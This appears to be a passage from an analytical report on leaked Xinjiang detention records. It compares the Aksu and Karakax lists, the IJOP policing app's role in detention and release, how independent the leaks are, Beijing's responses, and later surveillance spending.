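The record most similar to the Aksu List comes from Karakax, a county in neighbouring Hotan prefecture. The Karakax List is a 137-page PDF in which local officials assess whether 311 camp detainees should be released. The latest date in it is in March 2019. Adrian Zenz (2020) analysed it in *The Karakax List*, and Anderson, Morgret and Szadziewski (2020) did so in *Ideological Transformation*, for the Uyghur Human Rights Project, a Washington nonprofit. Both analyses appeared in February 2020, ten months before Human Rights Watch's release on Aksu.

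### The two lists compared

| | Aksu List | Karakax List |
|---|---|---|
| People | More than 2,000 | 311 |
| What they have in common | The IJOP apparently flagged them | A relative who went abroad and did not return |
| Women | About half | 9% |
| Entry into the camps | Mid-2016 to late 2018 | April 2017 to October 2018, where given |
| Mentions of the IJOP | Columns for the batch and the reason for the flag | Scattered, mainly in notes on relatives and neighbours |
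| Verdict on release | None reported | One or more for each person |

The share of women is the largest unexplained difference. Zenz had found a similar male majority in earlier samples of camp detainees, so the Aksu List is unusual. Human Rights Watch does not explain why. The list may cover a facility for women, or officials in Aksu may have detained whole families more often.

Human Rights Watch's Aksu release misleadingly describes the Karakax List as a list of people detained for having relatives abroad. All 311 had such relatives, but Zenz found that links abroad were not the main reason for most of the detentions. Anderson and colleagues counted only four people whose recorded reasons included a relative abroad. Breaches of birth policy (115 people), being an "unsafe" person born in the 1980s or later (91), an earlier offence (40), and a veil or beard (33) were far more common. Applying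 for a passport was a reason for 25 people, some of whom had never left China. Some people had more than one reason. When the list came out, Human Rights Watch said that nothing these detainees had done was illegal, but the birth-policy cases contradict this.

The Karakax figures come from a column of officials' reasons, while the Aksu List finding concerns the IJOP's flags. Most of the Aksu flags concerned relationships or communications, yet Karakax officials gave overseas communication as a reason for only two people. These results could both be accurate if the IJOP mostly identified people through their contacts and officials then wrote down whatever else they could hold against them, such as an extra child. Some of the Karakax notes fit that pattern. For example, the IJOP flagged one detainee's neighbour for living or travelling with people it classed as high-risk.

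The Karakax List also helps interpret the Aksu entries that give only a distrusted age group. Zenz examined 484 people whom the file shows as interned, including relatives of the 311. Officials had labelled 116 of them "untrustworthy", and for 88 this was effectively the only reason for internment. Since 98 of the 116 labels referred to a decade of birth, at least 70 people had such a label and effectively no other reason recorded. In one case, officials wrote in the verdict on release that the person had no extreme religious thinking. Officials in Karakax therefore interned people for little more than belonging to a suspect generation, which makes it more plausible that the Aksu entries reflect the same practice.

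### Work teams and software

The IJOP app has no category for being young, but Zenz found one on forms for the village work teams that visit homes. On one form, from Yarkand county in Kashgar, teams count residents by decade of birth and sort them into "focus", "average" and "trustworthy" persons. The form also has categories for men who once had long beards and women who once wore veils.

Based on this evidence, Zenz calls the work teams the backbone of the internment drive, even more so than researchers had thought. The teams supplied information to the IJOP and often investigated the people it flagged. They met in the evenings to review what they had gathered.

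The two are hard to separate in the teams' own reports. In one Hotan village of 154 households, the number of people in re-education rose from 6 to 21 in 2017, which the team attributed to both notifications from higher levels and its own investigations. In June 2017 a team in Uqturpan, a county in Aksu prefecture, reported that 54 "untrustworthy" people had gone to "study" as a result of its evaluation meetings, though the IJOP may have supplied some of those names.

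This is a serious objection to treating the software as the cause of the detentions, but the software is still relevant, because a cadre who visits 40 households can notice a beard but not a phone call from abroad. ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, raises a broader doubt. It found that no single database holds all the country's surveillance data, and that officials knew how poorly their systems were connected. That finding concerns China as a whole and is weaker evidence about Xinjiang, where the IJOP was meant to combine data.

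### Getting out of the camps

Officials also used the IJOP when deciding whether to release detainees. The China Cables, a set of official documents that journalists published in November 2019, include a manual for running the camps, under which officials had to check the IJOP for new problems with a detainee or the detainee's family before any release. The Karakax verdicts follow this logic, often recommending release because "no other issues" had arisen. Officials kept one man in detention after discovering that he was a WeChat friend of a Uyghur in Turkey whom they considered suspicious, though he denied the link.

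People could sometimes overrule a flag. Anderson and colleagues note that one woman whom the IJOP flagged avoided the camps because her employer vouched for her.

Zenz calculates that 74.3 percent of the 311 ended with a verdict of release. Anderson and colleagues' separate count of each person's last entry gives the same total, 231 people, but shows that "release" covered very different outcomes:

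| Last verdict | People |
|---|---|
| Community management and control | 98 |
| Finished, or safe | 77 |
| Work in the industrial park | 41 |
| Return to work | 11 |
| Official returned to post under continued management | 2 |
| Hotan Vocational School | 2 |

Most of the other 80 were to stay in the camps, 43 of them only until they had completed a minimum of one year. Those who left remained under watch, and some had to sign in every morning and received daily visits from cadres. At least some of the people in the industrial park had not finished re-education, since officials approved their work but refused to end their "training". Ms. T's weekday factory job would not have been unusual in Karakax.

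A detainee's release also depended on how their relatives behaved. Officials recorded whether they cooperated with the neighbourhood office, and recommended against releasing one person whose family sometimes failed to join flag-raising ceremonies on time.

### How independent the records are

Agreement between leaked documents is weaker evidence if they all come from the same person. The Karakax List and the China Cables came from the same source inside Xinjiang, and Asiye Abdulaheb, a Uyghur abroad, passed them on. Radio Free Asia received the Aksu List from an anonymous source. Nothing publicly known connects that source to the other leak, but outsiders cannot rule out a connection because neither source has been named.

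The most useful overlap is that the Aksu List, the Karakax List and the camp manual use the same three Chinese terms for the strictness levels. If the Aksu file existed in its present form in late 2018, a forger could not have copied the terms from the other two documents, because journalists and researchers did not publish the manual until November 2019 or the Karakax List until February 2020. The two lists also use the same label for distrusted people born in the 1980s and 1990s, and both mention false marriage certificates.

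This argument depends on the date. A forger can change metadata, and Human Rights Watch received the file only after the other documents were public, so the main evidence for the date is Radio Free Asia's account of when the source sent it. A former detainee could also have told a forger about the strictness levels. The shared terms are good evidence that whoever made the Aksu List had inside knowledge of the camps, but they don't show whether a particular person was detained for a particular reason.

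Outsiders have checked the Karakax List more thoroughly than the Aksu List. Zenz matched 337 people named in it with other records, mostly a cache of local government files and a leaked database from a facial recognition company. These matches rule out invented identities, but not forgery by someone with access to real ID numbers. The Karakax List supports the Aksu List only indirectly, by showing that officials elsewhere in Xinjiang kept similar records.

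A third source is the Urumqi police database that The Intercept obtained. Human Rights Watch's 2023 study of phone searches used a file list from the same database, so the two count as one source. The phone study does not show how the IJOP judged travel or family ties, which mattered more in Aksu. The Intercept (2021) also reports that former residents who had applied for asylum abroad appeared in the database as terrorists. This may help explain why officials treated contact with relatives abroad as dangerous.

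A hacker took the Xinjiang Police Files from police computers in two counties outside Aksu, and news organisations published them in May 2022. The files include thousands of photographs of detainees and orders to shoot people who tried to escape. They make it much harder to argue that the camps were schools, but they cannot confirm why officials in Aksu chose particular people to detain.

Interviews provide evidence that does not depend on leaked files. Amnesty International spoke to 55 former detainees for its 2021 report, and OHCHR's 2022 assessment drew on 40 interviews, 26 of them with people who had been detained or had worked in the facilities. Their accounts support the finding that ordinary behaviour could lead to detention in a camp, although some detainees thought the official reason was a pretext. Most witnesses in both groups had managed to leave China and may differ from those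 still there. Because Human Rights Watch withheld the names on the Aksu List, other investigators could not use their interviews to test individual entries.

### Beijing's answers

The Foreign Ministry said the Aksu findings were not worth refuting and did not answer any of the specific claims. The government has not explained what the spreadsheet is, if not a list of detainees, or why Ms. T was interrogated. CETC, the IJOP's supplier, did not respond to Human Rights Watch's request for comment.

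The Chinese embassy in London was more direct about the China Cables, calling them fabricated. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Karakax List, which came from the same source and names hundreds of people whom Zenz found in other records. The release rules in the China Cables manual also closely match the verdicts in the Karakax List, which makes it less likely, though still possible, that the source leaked one genuine document and forged others.

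Beijing's main defence is that the camps were vocational training centres, and by early 2020 it said everyone had left them. Satellite images partly support the second claim. Zenz could locate three of the four Karakax camps in the images, and all three lost their watchtowers and tall razor-wire fences in the first half of 2019. But some of the people who left went to supervised factory work, and others to prison.

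The claim about training has less support. The Karakax verdicts depend on whether people showed "a sincere attitude of regret", held stable thoughts and had cooperative relatives, whereas one would expect a training centre to record what its students had learned. The Urumqi database also appears to show fixed terms for some people in re-education, although the government has said that the length of a stay depends on progress.

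Beijing likewise dismissed OHCHR's assessment, which concluded that abuses in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity.

### Jobs, labour transfers and Yinchuan

Officials used the IJOP for more than choosing detainees. Government reports from 2018 and 2019 that Human Rights Watch found show that they also used its data to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, and to select model Communist Party members. Car dealers had to install ID card readers and cameras so that the authorities could check buyers and sellers against their records. A person could therefore be denied a job or a benefit because of the IJOP without being sent to a camp.

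In Turpan, in eastern Xinjiang, officials used the system to select politically reliable people for "labour transfers", which send groups of Uyghurs to factories elsewhere in China under close supervision. They also used medical data from a compulsory health check programme. Human Rights Watch describes conditions in these factories as often coercive. If so, a clean record gave limited protection, because it could make someone eligible for a placement they were in no position to refuse.

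There is less evidence that the IJOP is used outside Xinjiang. A procurement document from January 2020 shows that CETC built an IJOP in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, for about 281 million yuan, or nearly $43 million. Ningxia has China's highest concentration of Hui, a mainly Muslim people who do not speak a Turkic language. Human Rights Watch calls this evidence preliminary and says it is unclear how the system is used. CETC could have given the same name to a system with different rules.

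### The system and the detainees now

The best recent evidence on surveillance in Xinjiang comes from C4ADS, a Washington research group that works with public records. Its study *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026) analyses government purchases in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) reports that the records include about 112,000 from the Xinjiang government between September 2020 and April 2025. The search terms included "untrustworthy persons" and people "who went abroad and did not return", labels familiar from the Aksu and Karakax lists.

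The researchers counted only contracts with at least two of 165 surveillance-related terms, to exclude ordinary purchases such as school computers. Introvigne (2026), in *The Paper Trail of Repression*, reports that 368 Xinjiang contracts met this test and that police bureaus were the listed buyers in 55, or 15 percent. Kondi, however, calls police bureaus the primary buyers across the four regions. In Xinjiang, other agencies must have bought much of the equipment, either for themselves or for the police. C4ADS warns that the most sensitive contracts may never have been published.

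These purchases show that the authorities kept spending on surveillance long after the Aksu List was compiled, but they don't identify the software the police now use. C4ADS's *Hardwired Repression* (2026) refers to the IJOP in the present tense and found American and Taiwanese technology in plans for Xinjiang data centres from 2024 and 2025. The IJOP is probably still running in some form, since the authorities have good reason to keep a database that so many agencies use. However, there is no public proof that it is still running, and the system's rules may have changed considerably since 2018.

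Detention has changed too. In August 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) said that some camps appeared to have closed but that hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims remained in prison. Radio Free Asia's *China has half a million Uyghurs in prison or detention* (2025) describes growing use of *kanshousuo*, nominally jails for people awaiting trial, as the camps closed. Rian Thum, a historian of the Uyghurs, told the broadcaster that many former camp detainees had gone into forced labour or the formal prison system.

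Some people on the Aksu List have probably followed the same paths, but the Karakax figures are a poor guide to how many. They cover a small group from one part of another prefecture and end in 2019, so they miss any later prison sentences. When Human Rights Watch released its analysis in 2020, Maya Wang said the government owed the families an answer about where their relatives were. Apart from the second-hand news of Ms. T's factory job, Human Rights Watch has not reported what happened to anyone on the list.
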